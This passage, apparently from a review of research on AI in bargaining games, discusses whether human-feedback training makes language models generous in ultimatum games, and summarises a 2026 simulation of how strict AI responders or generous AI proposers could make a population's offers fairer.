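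Both studies suggest that training on human feedback helps explain the models' generosity. People who are paid to compare a model's answers know that they are training an AI. If they judge answers the way participants in the training condition played, they may teach models to be fairer than people ordinarily are. But the models differ in many ways besides their feedback, and neither study compared versions of the same model with and without that feedback. The models could also have learned about fair splits from the text they were trained on.

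### AI responders that refuse unfair offers

People who make low offers earn less with an AI that refuses them, but Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* that such an AI could still make a whole population fairer. They simulated 100 human proposers and 100 human responders. Proposers offered either half or a tenth of the sum, and responders either insisted on at least half or accepted a tenth. Occasionally, a simulated person compared her earnings with those of another player in the same role, human or AI, and might then copy that player's behaviour.

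The simulations then included AI players whose behaviour never changed, either proposers that always offered half or responders that always refused less than half. When the simulated people paid little attention to earnings, a single strict AI responder was enough to bring both groups to fair behaviour in the long run. When people almost always copied whoever earned more, it took about 58 strict responders, and generous AI proposers failed entirely.

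The payoffs explain the difference. A strict responder makes low offers less profitable, so human proposers have a reason to stop making them. A generous AI proposer doesn't change what a human proposer earns by offering a tenth, as long as human responders accept that offer. It also gives responders no reason to become stricter, because strict and lenient responders both receive half from it.

Song and colleagues also tried an AI proposer that offers half to responders who would refuse anything less, and a tenth to everyone else. It spread fairness more effectively than the AI that was generous to everyone, especially when people copied high earners closely. It works like the AI that learns from a single person, because responders who refuse low offers get better ones themselves. In the simulation, the AI knows in advance what each responder will accept, which a real system could only estimate.

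These results provide a possible prosocial reason for participants training an AI responder, as in the 2025 experiments, to reject $2. But the results are theoretical, and the simulated people had no sense of fairness and did not know they were training anything. The result for a single AI responder also depends on people copying others almost at random and on the AI never copying anyone. Real proposers might learn to make fair offers to AI responders and low ones to people.
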